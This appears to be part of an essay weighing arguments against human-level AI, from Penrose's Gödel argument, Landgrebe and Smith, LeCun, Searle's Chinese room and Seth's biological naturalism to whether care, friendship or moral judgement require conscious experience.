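1. Take any consistent system F of axioms and rules that a computer could apply and that is strong enough for arithmetic.
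2. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that amounts to "F cannot prove G".
3. If F is consistent, it can't prove G, so G is true.
4. People can see that G is true, so their reasoning must go beyond F.

The weak point is the last step. People can see that if F is consistent, then G is true, but F can prove that too. To know that G is true, they would also have to know that F is consistent, which would be hard to establish for a system complicated enough to capture all of a mathematician's reasoning. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) accepts that Gödel's limits also apply to human mathematical reasoning if we model it as a finite formal system.

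Penrose concluded that the brain must use physical processes that no computer can simulate, but there is no generally accepted evidence for them. Also, a machine could match mathematicians without proving every truth, as long as it could prove what they can. AI systems have recently solved open problems, which makes it hard to see what mathematical work would require the insight Penrose says machines lack, although it doesn't refute his argument about what is possible in principle.

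### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) defend their long-standing claim that human-level AI is mathematically impossible. They argue that people and their surroundings are complex systems, which keep changing and respond to context. Computers run mathematical models, and nobody can build an adequate model of such a system, so no program can reproduce its behaviour.

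Their argument relies on ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They give the example of a non-ergodic gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal probability. Averaged over all possible players, wealth grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins and loses equally often loses about 5% a round, because a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After 100 rounds, that player has about half a percent of the original stake, even though the average across all possible players has grown more than a hundredfold.

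A related problem is that good results in machine learning training guarantee good results later only if the new data follow the same distribution, and human life keeps changing. Landgrebe and Smith are right that there is no guarantee, but this doesn't make success impossible. People also learn from a past that differs from the future. Landgrebe and Smith say the brain can respond adequately to new situations without preparation, but they don't show why a physical brain can do this and no machine can.

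They also argue that engineers couldn't simulate a brain exactly, because nobody can measure the starting state of its roughly 10²⁶ particles. This is a good objection to copying a brain particle by particle, but AlphaZero plays chess well without containing a model of a grandmaster. Weather forecasters can't model the atmosphere completely, yet they can usually say whether it will rain tomorrow. A partial model may be good enough for a job, especially since people also rely on partial models.

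Landgrebe and Smith make one testable prediction, that constantly renewed tests on unseen material will show that machines can't handle sequences absent from their training. As evidence, they cite SWE-bench Pro, a newer test on which leading models scored about 23% at its release, compared with more than 70% on SWE-bench Verified. They acknowledge that the newer test is also harder, and that a flawed benchmark doesn't prove an ability is absent.

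As stated, the prediction already looks wrong. GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, and AI has solved mathematical problems that nobody had solved before, so the solutions could not have been in its training data. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that games and proofs have fixed rules. Jobs whose requirements keep changing would test their view better, and AI has been less impressive at doing real work reliably.

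### LeCun on language models

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, expects machines to reach human-level intelligence but doesn't think language models are the way to get there. He argues that a machine needs a world model, which lets it predict the consequences of its actions. Guerzhoy interprets this as a claim about learning. A large enough network could represent a world model, so the question is whether it can learn one from text.

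LeCun gave an example in 2022. If you push a table, an object on it moves too. He thought this was too obvious for anyone to write down, so that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Language models were soon answering such questions correctly.

In 2023, he argued that errors would accumulate. If each token has a probability e of taking an answer irreversibly off course, the probability that an answer of n tokens stays correct is

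(1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance of an output with no errors is 37% for 1,000 tokens and about 1 in 22,000 for 10,000. But models can often notice and correct their mistakes, and long chains of reasoning have made them better at hard problems.

LeCun's comparisons with physical learning have held up better. He points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while machines need far more experience. Today's leading systems also train on images and by trial and error, so their successes don't show that text alone is enough. Even if he is right about language models, his criticism matters little for what AI can do by 2100, because researchers have decades to develop the alternatives he recommends.

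### Searle's Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) grants that a machine might perform perfectly. Searle imagines a man in a room with a rule book. The man knows no Chinese, but when people pass him questions in Chinese, he follows the rules to choose which symbols to pass back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands none of them. Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding, since the man does everything a computer would do.

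A common reply is that the whole system understands Chinese, even though the man doesn't. A post to the Humanist Discussion Group, a mailing list, applies the philosopher Daniel Dennett's version of this reply to language models. Brains understand things even though no individual neuron seems to. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book, leave the room and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that his head would then contain a second system that did understand it.

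Intuitions about a man with a book may also be a poor guide to large language models. The largest version of Llama 3.1 performs about 800 billion arithmetic operations for each token, which is a word or part of a word. A man doing one operation a second would need about 26,000 years to produce one token.

Searle also pointed out that a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet, though a simulated calculator does add. The disagreement is about whether simulated understanding would be real understanding, and the Chinese room doesn't settle that. If Searle is right, machines could do every human job without understanding any of it. He didn't rule out artificial minds altogether, since he regarded the brain as a kind of machine.

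### Whether consciousness needs life

The neuroscientist Anil Seth distinguishes intelligence, which is about doing things, from consciousness, which is about feeling or being. People expect the two to go together because they do in humans. In a 2025 article, *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he argues that consciousness may depend on being alive.

Seth thinks the brain's basic job is to keep the body alive by predicting and regulating its condition, and that emotion and the sense of self grow out of this. A brain's activity constantly changes the brain itself, whereas a computer's program is separate from its hardware. Language models also have no metabolism to maintain. Seth offers this as a serious possibility rather than a proof. All uncontroversially conscious beings are alive, but they all have nervous systems too, so these examples alone can't show which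 feature matters.

Functionalists think a mental state depends on what it does, not what it is made of. Pain, for example, is the state that injury causes and that makes a creature protect itself, complain and learn. The philosopher David Chalmers supports a related view by imagining that surgeons replace a person's neurons one by one with chips that work identically. The person would behave the same throughout, so it would be strange if experience faded without the person noticing. Seth doubts that this is possible, because living neurons do much more than pass signals. Functionalists can reply that only some of what neurons do matters for experience, but nobody knows which parts.

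In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues proposed assessing AI systems for consciousness using 14 indicators drawn from scientific theories. They provisionally assumed that the right computation is enough for consciousness. The indicators include a global workspace and the ability to monitor how reliable one's own perceptions are. The researchers looked mainly at how a system works, because a model trained on human writing can talk about feelings whether or not it has any. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among the systems of the time, but no obvious technical barrier to building one.

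Their 2025 version, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, uses the indicators to adjust the probability that a system is conscious. The workspace found in Claude is relevant to one group of these indicators. But the result depends on one's view of functionalism. Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance that computation is enough for consciousness, and that otherwise life is necessary, could give a non-living computer at most a 40% chance of being conscious, even if it had every indicator.

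### Whether any skill needs experience

A lack of conscious experience would stop a machine from matching human skills only if some skill requires such experience. Feelings seem to help people do things. Pain, for example, makes us protect an injury, but a robot could use a sensor to protect a damaged arm. The skills most likely to require conscious experience are care, friendship and moral judgement.

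A machine might do much of a carer's work without feeling anything, including noticing distress, changing a dressing or finding the right words. In a 2024 study, Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak found that AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but that people felt less heard when they learned a reply came from AI. The first result concerns how well the machine did the task, and the second people's preference for a human. The study covered only written messages, so it doesn't show that a machine could comfort a dying patient through the night.

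The distinction is harder to maintain when a patient wants someone who truly cares. If the patient would take no comfort from a carer known to feel nothing, an unfeeling machine can't provide that comfort honestly, however skilful it is. The AI Impacts surveys avoid this problem by excluding work for which being human is itself an advantage. Without that exclusion, a preference for human workers could prevent machines from ever meeting the definition of HLMI.

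Friendship involves skills too, such as listening, remembering and being tactful. A machine might do all of these better than most people and still not be a friend, if friendship requires caring about someone and caring requires experience. But friendship is a relationship as well as a set of skills. Similarly, people still watch Magnus Carlsen play chess, even though computers play better, because they are interested in what a person can do.

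For moral judgement, the best argument is that nobody can fully appreciate how bad suffering is without having suffered. Yet a male obstetrician can make good decisions about the pain of childbirth by listening to his patients and learning from other cases. He has felt other pain, so the comparison with a machine isn't perfect. It is also hard to test whether a machine's moral judgements are as good as a person's, because people disagree about the right answers. Even if a machine made better decisions than any judge, a defendant might reasonably want a human to take responsibility for the sentence.
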